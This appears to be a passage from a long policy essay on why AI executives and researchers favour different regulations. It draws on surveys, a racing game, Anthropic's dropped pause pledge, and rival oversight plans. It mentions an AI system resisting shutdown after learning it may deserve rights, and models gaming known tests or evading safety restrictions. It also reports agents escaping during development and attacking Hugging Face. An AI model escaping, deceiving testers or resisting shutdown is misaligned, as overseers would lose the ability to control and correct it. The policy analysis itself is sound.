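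People who thought future AI systems would be tools "without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective. People with the contrasting "uncontrollable agent" perspective believe that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

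These beliefs were related to how soon respondents wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn AI off 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring a policy preference, but someone can want AGI to arrive later without wanting a law to delay it.

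The two groups were also less distinct than their names suggest. Field identified them from correlations between beliefs and did not count how many people belonged to each. Field included correlations as low as 0.25, at which one belief explains only about 6% of the variation in another. Many people must have given mixed answers. At least 20% agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second.

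Field found that people who knew less about AI safety research were less worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than people, thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those familiar with it. But worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

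The sample makes firm conclusions difficult. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and Field recruited them as engineers and researchers, not executives.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is a larger study, first published in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. The researchers used AI models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from Lex Fridman podcast interviews between 2018 and March 2026. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models then sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

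On existential risk, the study extracted 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Each optimistic conclusion was paired with every pessimistic one from a different person, and the models classified 82% of these pairs as contradictory. The models then looked for the roots of each contradiction, meaning the disagreements that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

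About 40% of the roots concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% concerned current facts, and only 11% concerned values. So the optimists and pessimists mostly agreed that a catastrophe would be terrible but disagreed about whether and how it would happen. In the model above, they would differ more over p and r than over L.

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

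Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate over existential risk as "design" versus "emergence". Optimists often treat AI as a product whose makers can decide how it behaves, while pessimists expect it to develop abilities and fail in ways its makers did not foresee. This is close to the division between people who see AI as a tool and people who see its capability as the danger.

Altman and the investor Ray Dalio show more directly how people who expect the same harm can want different policies. Both said that AI would eliminate jobs. Altman thought the transition would lead to a richer society and was no cause for concern, while Dalio wanted governments to treat it as an emergency. They disagreed partly about causes, such as whether the labour market would correct itself without intervention. If Altman was right that it would, a new policy would have little to fix, so r would be low. They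 also disagreed about values, including whether a change that is good on average justifies urgent action to help those it harms.

These results describe how people argue in public, and their real reasons may be different. The guests are also people whom one interviewer found interesting, and most of the analysis concerns beliefs about AI rather than laws. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they are much weaker evidence than as many independent disagreements would be. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error.

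The AI models' reliability is harder to judge. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and fully accepted 196, but they compared the arguments with summaries that the models had also written. The students didn't check how well the models sorted disagreements into types, which the main result depends on. To support that result, Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project in which experts with opposing views spent months discussing AI risk. It also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals.

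### Why a fearful company may want a rule that binds everyone

The chief executive of a frontier laboratory has a further reason to care about the form of a rule. If the laboratory slows down alone, its competitors may simply overtake it. A game with two companies shows how this could happen. Each company either slows down or races, and higher numbers are better for it:

| | Company 2 slows | Company 2 races |
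|---|---|---|
| Company 1 slows | 3 for each | 1 for Company 1, 4 for Company 2 |
| Company 1 races | 4 for Company 1, 1 for Company 2 | 2 for each |

If Company 2 slows down, Company 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Company 2 races, Company 1 gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for Company 1 in both cases, and the same is true for Company 2. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

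Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. Racing then yields 2 instead of 4 if the other company slows down, and 0 instead of 2 if it races. Slowing down is now better whatever the other company does, so both slow down and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty greater than 1 would have the same effect.

A company can therefore race today and sincerely ask for a law that would stop it from racing. But we can't tell from the numbers why the companies prefer the result in which both slow down. They might fear a catastrophe, or they might just want to save money by competing less. If they just want to save money, an agreement between them would be an ordinary cartel. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has called the leading laboratories' plans "a cartel by any other name" (Huang and Isaac, *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an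 AI slowdown*).

#### Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety pledge, a decision that follows the logic of this game. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out the safeguards the company needed before its models reached certain levels of capability. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed this requirement.

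Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

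The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. These promises go further than the game predicts, though Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold. In the game, a company that cared only about its own result would race even against a slow competitor.

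The change was also smaller than it appears. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the earlier versions already had an escape clause. In the first version it applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach a dangerous threshold. Williams and Freund still worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation.

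Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It had struggled to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It described the political climate as hostile to regulation, and thought that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had concluded that its highest security standard was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

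Anthropic's motives are hard to infer from this decision. A company that feared a catastrophe might have dropped the pledge to keep a less careful developer from taking the lead, but so might a company that only wanted to keep selling better models. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it was worried about had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before competition forced it to.

Williams and Freund suggest that a better test of whether Anthropic believes no company can act alone is whether it pushes hard for regulation that binds them all. In March, Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short of this. Amodei's call in June for an agency that could block dangerous models fits the argument much better. The October draft bill fits it less well than his call does, because it let the government block a model only in very narrow circumstances.

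### Sacks's objection

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his call for pacing, Sacks replied that the leading laboratories didn't need anyone's permission to slow down if their unreleased models scared them. "You guys are the frontier", he wrote to Amodei and Altman. He argued that they could slow down because Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most capable AI and, he claimed, a growing lead. He added that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence, their simplest option was to "agree not to build it".

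Sacks also thought that slowing down would be good for business, because customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably and a damaging cyberattack could lead to enormous claims for compensation. In terms of the game, he thought the penalty for racing already existed. If lawsuits and lost customers reduce a racing company's payoff by more than 1, both companies will slow down without a new law.

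This is a reasonable argument about harms that are moderately large and easy to trace to a product. Some governments also rely on liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict liability rules in Europe start on 9 December. Under strict liability, someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. But liability is least suited to preventing the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Liability therefore gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that costs ten times its value than one that costs twice its value.

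The usual reply to the rest of Sacks's argument is that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Chinese laboratories could catch up while Anthropic and OpenAI waited. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, agreed that developers were free to slow down but added that "their competitors won't".

The strength of this reply depends on how far Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of their competitors. If their lead is as large as Sacks says, they could slow down for months without losing it, and Anthropic's own policy promises a delay in some such cases. If the lead is only a few weeks, slowing down would achieve very little without a rule that also binds their competitors.

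Antitrust law is another obstacle, at least if Sacks wants the companies to make an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American law usually treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal per se, meaning a court won't consider the reasons for it. A joint pause could count as such an agreement, since the companies would be promising not to develop or release products. Even if a court considered their reasons, it might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

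A company that slows down on its own faces little antitrust risk, because the relevant law applies to agreements between companies. Sacks told the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence, but also to stop pretending that they needed an exception from antitrust law. If he meant that each company should decide separately, they could follow his advice legally, but neither could rely on the other to keep its word. If he meant a real agreement, they might well need the exception.

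Felstead points out that firm commitments, compliance checks and consequences for companies that break the deal would make a joint pause effective, but would also help to prove an illegal agreement. If each laboratory signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement would be easier to defend but still risky. A promise from the Trump administration not to sue wouldn't remove the risk, because state attorneys general could still bring cases and private claimants could seek three times their losses.

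Felstead thinks federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on safety agreements. A law requiring laboratories to stop at certain capability levels would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. But a narrow antitrust exception would also let them agree on a pause, without forcing anyone to join. The antitrust problem by itself therefore justifies much less than a compulsory slowdown. The case for compulsion depends more on the concern that some companies would refuse to join or secretly break the agreement.

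Sacks wrote that if the companies didn't slow down voluntarily, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But in the racing game, a company that sincerely fears AI will also keep racing until a rule binds its competitors, so a refusal to slow down voluntarily would be weak evidence of insincerity. A long voluntary slowdown would be more informative, because it would be expensive for a company that was only pretending to be afraid. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone the main training of its next model by several weeks is modest evidence of this kind.

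## Which dangers executives fear, and which rules each fear leads to

Executives who are equally worried about AI may be worried about different things. Someone who expects terrorists to use AI to make a virus has reason to want a different law from someone who expects mass unemployment. So the harm an executive fears should help predict which rule they will support. It predicts this fairly well for catastrophic harms, but much less well for lesser ones such as job loss.

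### Loss of control and extinction

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis wrote that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it. He thinks developers will need strong safeguards to keep control of systems that act independently and improve themselves. He is confident that people can solve the technical problems, but only if they give themselves enough time.

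The fear of losing control of AI leads to testing before release, because people might be unable to regain control of a very capable system. Hassabis wants testers to look for signs of deception and for attempts to get around safety restrictions. He also wants them eventually to write tests that the companies haven't seen, because a company could train its model to do well on known tests without making it safer.

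A test before release comes too late if a model escapes during development, as OpenAI's agents did before attacking Hugging Face. An executive who mainly fears losing control therefore has good reason to want rules on training and internal use as well, and to want development to slow down if safety research falls behind. Under Hassabis's plan, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown.

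In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that greater dangers call for stricter rules. In June he compared current models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which can kill many people, a risk governments manage through testing. He thought later models might be more like nuclear material and threaten humanity, in which case he would want stricter rules.

### Biological and cyber misuse

A criminal needs access to a model to misuse it, so fear of misuse leads first to limits on access. These limits are especially useful against cyberattacks, because defenders who get a model first can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an Anthropic summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. OpenAI agreed to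 release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners.

A head start probably helps less against biological weapons. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, because people can't patch their bodies the way they patch software. This strengthens the case for withholding dangerous capabilities from the public altogether.

But limits on access can't stop someone from misusing a model that anyone can download. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises a speech in which Altman warned that people could create pathogens with open-source biology models. He proposed "resilience", or making society better able to withstand an attack. Anthropic similarly proposes screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures would help no matter which model an attacker had used.

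Fear of misuse is also a reason to support security rules, since a thief could copy a model that its developer had never released. It is a reason to support audits too, which would check that the promised protections exist. Incident reports would let governments and other companies learn from one attack before the next. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Under that proposal, a loss of control counted as an incident only if it caused death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not have qualified, although Anthropic's October draft bill was broader on this point.

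### The plans of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis

By mid-July 2026, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had all published plans for regulating frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares each plan to an existing agency. Amodei's is like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Hassabis's is like FINRA, a private body that regulates Wall Street and is funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Altman's is like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

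Altman's plan is the least detailed. In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, he proposed a US-led international forum to set standards and assess risks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules. OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is the best guide to the domestic rules he might accept, though he may not agree with every detail. The table uses this blueprint for OpenAI. For Anthropic, it combines Amodei's essay with the longer framework the company published alongside it.

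| | Amodei and Anthropic | Hassabis | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The company, and an independent evaluator or government agency | A new standards body, funded mostly by industry, with help from federal agencies | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office |
| Who decides on release | The company, but the government can block or reverse the release | The company at first; later, the model must pass the body's tests | The company |
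| What can stop a model | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Failing the tests, once they are compulsory | Nothing permanently; an unfinished evaluation can delay release until a legal deadline |
| State laws | Stay in force unless federal law is at least as strong; even then, preemption is narrow | Not mentioned | Federal law overrides state laws on the same risks |

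The three men agree less than Axios suggests, at least on domestic rules. Axios reports that all three want bodies that can limit access to models deemed too dangerous, but OpenAI's blueprint says CAISI should recommend changes, "not … approve or block deployments". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) rightly calls Anthropic's position on this sharply different.

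Axios also makes Amodei's plan sound stricter than it is by describing a power to block models "from Day 1". Anthropic's framework would let policymakers begin with a lighter approach. It would also let them require the agency to go to court, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

On the ladder of regulatory preference, OpenAI's blueprint is on the fifth rung and Amodei's plan is on the sixth. Hassabis's plan would start on the third, with companies voluntarily sharing models up to 30 days before release, and move to the sixth once the tests proved reliable. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said his proposed watchdog should ideally be operating before the end of the year.

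#### Which differences come from different fears

The three plans cover nearly the same dangers. Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI all name cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. So different fears can't easily explain why OpenAI would leave the final decision to the company.

OpenAI's stated reasons are that CAISI needs more staff, money and expertise before it takes on large new duties, and that no single institution should act as gatekeeper. Hassabis also wants evidence that the tests work before they become compulsory. Amodei thinks the risks have already arrived and that transparency is no longer enough. They seem to disagree mainly about how well a regulator would work and how soon, which corresponds to r in the earlier model of when a rule is worth having.

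The disagreement over state laws doesn't come from different fears either. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that states lack the expertise and access to classified systems needed to manage national security risks. This is a good reason to let federal experts test whether models can help someone make biological weapons, but a much weaker reason to stop a state from requiring audits or a public safety plan, neither of which needs classified information. Lehane also argues that a patchwork of laws would divert developers' resources from safety, but this depends on how much the laws differ. He wants states to pass matching laws until Congress acts.

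The plans also differ on which models they cover. Anthropic's rules would apply only if a company used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $500 million would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Hassabis would cover any model that scored highly enough on a set of capability tests, including foreign and open-weight models. His approach better fits a fear of what models can do. Anthropic's is easier on small companies but relies on dangerous models being expensive to train. Anthropic accepts that this may change and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

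Some details of executives' proposals reflect particular fears. OpenAI's blueprint focuses most on recursive self-improvement, which could happen inside a company long before it releases anything. OpenAI therefore proposes regular outside assessments of how companies use their models internally, as well as tests before release. Altman fears that commercial pressure will make laboratories race unsafely. This partly explains why he wants an international forum, since a purely American law could leave foreign competitors free to race.

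### Power held by a few companies

Altman has also said that AI must be widely available to avoid a dangerous centralisation of power, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Two remedies follow from this fear. One is open-weight models, which let people use AI without a large company's permission, though executives, including Meta's, may also favour them for commercial reasons. The other is competition policy, which could block mergers between leading companies or stop those companies from shutting out smaller rivals.

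Both remedies can conflict with rules meant to address other fears. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so someone who fears both concentrated power and biological weapons has to decide which danger is worse. Compulsory testing may also strengthen the largest companies, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have the lawyers and security teams it requires. Hassabis tries to limit this problem by exempting models below the frontier and putting representatives of open-source developers on the standards body's board.

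Altman's international forum would spread access to AI, but only to participants that follow its rules. This could reduce the power of individual companies while giving a great deal of power to the forum and the government that leads it.

Amodei fears powerful governments as well as powerful companies. He cites the East India Company as a business that took on some functions of a state, and thinks neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. His remedies include independent checks on AI companies, a ban on fully autonomous weapons within the United States, and a right for people to defend themselves against government action with AI as capable as the government's. Someone who knew only that he feared concentrated power could hardly have predicted this list, because the remedy depends on whose power one fears.

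### AI that claims rights

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft worries about one way people might lose control. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) argues that AI systems are not conscious and that companies must not train them to act as though they were. He objects to the constitution that Anthropic uses in training Claude. In it, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally.

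Suleyman thinks a system that learns it may deserve rights could come to expect freedoms and protections, and would then be much harder to switch off. He also argues that Claude's training encourages its statements about possible feelings, so they aren't independent evidence of consciousness (CNA, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*).

He wants a correspondingly narrow remedy, in which companies agree on norms for training documents and publish any speculation about an AI's inner life separately. This would be on the third rung of the ladder if companies adopted the norms voluntarily. He and Amodei both think controlling superintelligence will be extremely hard, but they have focused on different causes of failure and so have proposed different rules.

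Whether AI is conscious and whether such documents make it harder to control are separate questions. Researchers could study the second by training similar models with and without the disputed passages and comparing how they respond to being shut down. Removing the passages might make little difference, because models also learn about consciousness and rights from books and websites in their training data. But if the passages did make models resist shutdown, even people who take AI welfare seriously would have a strong reason to change them.

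### Job loss and the dispute between Amodei and Huang

In a May 2025 interview, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Jensen Huang said the following month that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang expected AI to change everyone's job, including his own, and later argued that higher productivity would lead to job losses only if the world ran out of ideas.

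Huang's argument resembles the Jevons paradox. If AI makes software cheaper to write, for example, people may want so much more of it that companies still need as many programmers. Comparative advantage is another reason for hope, because even if AI is better at everything, people can find useful work in whatever they do least badly compared with AI. Amodei recognises both mechanisms but thinks AI may advance too quickly for them to work. He also thinks it could replace a much wider range of human thinking than earlier technologies did, leaving displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into.

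Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so employment figures for 2026 can't refute it. They also can't confirm it unless analysts separate the effect of AI from those of interest rates, trade and business cycles. He says governments need to track AI's effect on jobs more carefully.

Amodei wrote in June that lasting job loss is "undesirable and dangerous", but his remedies do not include limits on AI development. They include:

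- Wage insurance, which pays the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. A worker who went from $60,000 a year to $45,000 would receive $15,000.
- Tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and grants for retraining.
- Income support for a large part of the workforce if demand for labour falls permanently. Taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for it.

Under Amodei's plan, the government could block a model only for the four catastrophic risks that the tests cover. A model that could replace millions of workers but posed none of those risks could still be sold. So Amodei can expect severe job losses without wanting a law to block the models that cause them. Anthropic's economic policy framework similarly focuses on financial support, partly because money is easier to provide than meaningful work.

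#### Why disruption gives weaker guidance than extinction

Executives who fear extinction can't rely on liability or any other remedy that works only after the harm. That leaves fairly few options, most of which would change how developers behave, through tests, a slowdown or a ban. Executives disagree about which of these would work.

A government can repair much of the damage from job loss afterwards and can pay for this with the wealth that AI creates. Slowing AI down would delay both the job losses and the wealth. Job loss can also result from AI working as its makers intended, so a model could pass every safety test and still put many people out of work.

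Whether an executive favors income support, retraining or neither depends heavily on their views about taxes and the role of the state. Wage insurance might appeal even to people who disagree about the forecast, since it would cost little if Huang turned out to be right. The main argument for slowing development because of job loss is that workers and governments need time to adapt. It is strongest if jobs disappear faster than governments can set up support.

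### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that few researchers name extinction as their main worry. If most people in AI mainly feared extinction, the harm they feared would be a better guide to their policies. The University College London team surveyed published AI researchers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. It sorted by hand the 3,718 answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

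Only about 3% named existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (11%), careless or inappropriate use (10%), misinformation (9%), jobs (7%) and the concentration of power (about 4%). Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the share naming existential risk was similar in universities and industry.

The 3% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided the answers. Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, and smaller groups mentioned human disempowerment, advanced AI or unspecified safety problems. Even combined with existential risk, these categories make up at most 12% of answers.

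Naming a chief worry is also different from estimating its probability. One researcher might give extinction a 5% chance but name misinformation because they are almost certain that AI will spread it. A colleague who gives extinction only a 1% chance might still name extinction because it would be so much worse. Only the colleague would count towards the 3%, despite thinking extinction less likely. The result is therefore compatible with the median estimate of 5% that Grace and colleagues found.

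O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that earlier survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. The criticism is reasonable, but their own question doesn't measure how likely respondents think any harm is. They also conclude that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The survey alone doesn't justify this, because the attention a danger deserves depends on its probability and severity as well as on how many people rank it first.

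The answers may still give some indication of the type of rule people want. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious, inappropriate, excessive or uncritical use of AI. Karanam notes that this fits the view of some technology optimists that governments should regulate the use of AI but not its development. An executive who mainly worries about misuse could share that view, or could want developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities first, as Amodei does.

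## How a company's business affects the rules its leaders want

A strict rule on frontier models could cost one company billions of dollars and barely change another's income. Executives who agree about AI's dangers might therefore still disagree about regulation for commercial reasons. Most positions that executives take are roughly what self-interest would predict, but many are also what their stated beliefs would predict. Cases where self-interest and beliefs predict different positions are rarer, but they give better evidence of which one influences executives.

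### What a strict rule would do to each type of company

Imagine a law under which a regulator must approve the most capable models before release and can delay the training of new ones.

A frontier laboratory would lose income whenever it had to delay a model, because customers pay for better models. But a law that imposed delays might also keep new competitors out and let the leading laboratories spend less on trying to overtake one another. A laboratory acting in its own interest would therefore support rules it already follows and resist a regulator that could stop its models. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its narrow draft bill fit this prediction, but Amodei's call for an agency that can block models does not. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint. It argues that their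 leaders tend to believe in AI's benefits and expect large personal rewards. This account fits OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 better than it fits Amodei's proposals.

Nvidia sells more chips when laboratories train larger models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales, while an audit of another company's model would cost it almost nothing. Huang's positions fit these interests. He opposes a compulsory slowdown but signed the White House accord, which includes outside audits.

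Nvidia has a more direct stake in export limits. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia lost an estimated $50 billion in sales because it could not sell its most advanced chips to China. The company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, still only about 0.01% of that sum. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Congress also dropped limits on such sales from its annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government.

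Nvidia may gain little from this success. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and the company says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November, members of both parties were trying to add tighter limits to the next defence bill, possibly including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

Publishers of open-weight models couldn't obey some rules, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Meta released the weights of its Llama models and earns most of its money from advertising, so it has less need than OpenAI or Anthropic to charge for access to a model. Free models can also weaken competitors that charge. Meta therefore has reason to oppose compulsory approval and any duty to control what users do later, which is consistent with its objections to SB 1047 and its spending against state rules. Zuckerberg's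 reliance on liability is less consistent with Meta's interests, since a court might hold the company responsible for what users do with its models, though he may expect courts to blame the users instead.

Nvidia has an interest in open-weight models too, because people need chips to run them. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, which distributes such models. The French start-up Mistral also publishes open-weight models. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and two of them independently mentioned that Cédric O, a former French official and co-founder of Mistral, had lobbied to exempt the company from the European Union's AI Act.

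Venture investors mostly fund companies that build on other people's models, so the imaginary law would cost those companies little directly. But it could make models more expensive or open-weight ones scarcer. Venture funds also tend to earn most of their profits from the few start-ups that become very large, and those are the most likely to outgrow an exemption for small companies. Self-interested venture investors would therefore be expected to oppose the law, and Andreessen Horowitz has opposed such laws. An investor with a large stake in a frontier laboratory would have more mixed interests.

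Cloud providers would lose some business if laboratories trained less, but they can profit from any model that runs on their computers. These incentives suggest they would accept audits, oppose limits on computing power and want many companies to offer models. Nadella took roughly this position in his reply to Amodei. But Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its interests differ from those of a pure cloud provider. Export rules can affect cloud providers too. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the bills behind the proposed chip limits, would also ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

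If developers had to test their models, companies that only buy AI might pay more and wait longer for new models, but they wouldn't have to do the testing. Self-interest should therefore lead buyers to favour duties on developers and resist duties on users. Developers have the opposite interest, and one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that lobbying would shift duties from developers to the companies that deploy their models. However, most managers in the University of Maryland's survey supported a transparency duty that would bind their own companies, which suggests that buyers are less selfish than this reasoning implies.

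### Regulatory capture and the bootleggers

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) gave the classic explanation of why a company might want regulation. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can increase its profits by using the state's power to force people to do things. It often gains more from control over who may enter the market than from subsidies, because subsidies attract new companies that take a share of the money. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. Industries also seek rules that hold back substitutes for their products or help them fix prices.

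Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so railways with short hauls had the most reason to want strict limits. States where railways had shorter average hauls did have stricter limits, even after he allowed for road quality and the number of trucks on farms. The three factors together explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, so the limits may have reflected the public's interest in protecting roads as well as the railways' interests.

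Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate the idea with it. A critique in ProMarket objects that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" overstates the case. The economist Sam Peltzman made a more moderate argument, summarised in Conversable Economist (2022), that even rules that improve health or safety can weaken competition, because large companies can pay the administrative costs more easily. Drug approval puts small innovators at this disadvantage, and the American banking reforms of 2010, known as Dodd-Frank, led many smaller banks to leave the market.

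Stigler's theory doesn't explain why the public would accept rules that serve an industry, but Yandle (1983) offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. As a government economist, he had been surprised to find companies that feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He compared such rules to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, and their moral case makes the laws popular. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support the laws because they profit when their legal competitors are closed.

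In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applied this comparison to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and claimed that large banks had turned Dodd-Frank to their own advantage. He also called paid AI safety researchers bootleggers. This is less persuasive, because although researchers may well gain from public alarm, being paid to study a danger doesn't show that they invented it.

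Andreessen accepted that exposing people's motives does not remove the need to answer their arguments. The motives of those who oppose regulation deserve the same scrutiny. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen wants companies to build AI without government interference and open-source AI to spread without barriers. Both policies would probably help the start-ups his firm invests in. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of regulatory capture seem to serve their own interests, citing Andreessen as an example.

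### Fixed costs and delays

A simple calculation shows how a safety law could protect large companies even if nobody designed it to. Suppose every AI company had to spend $5 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% |

The cost might force the smallest company to close or sell itself, but it would barely affect the largest. But a company with $20 million in revenue couldn't afford to train a frontier model. One economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the worry about barriers to entry didn't apply to training runs that cost a billion dollars. The $5 million would add only 0.5% to the cost of such a run. Fixed costs therefore matter most if a law also covers companies that adapt existing models or train smaller ones.

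Unlike the fixed cost, the loss from delay is larger for companies that earn more from new models or release them more often. If approval took 60 days, and a new model would have earned $10 billion a year, its developer could lose about $1.6 billion, more than 300 times the fixed cost. The loss would be smaller if customers bought the model later. A large company that wanted to use regulation against small competitors should therefore prefer paperwork to delay, but Amodei has asked for both.

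### The case against Anthropic and OpenAI

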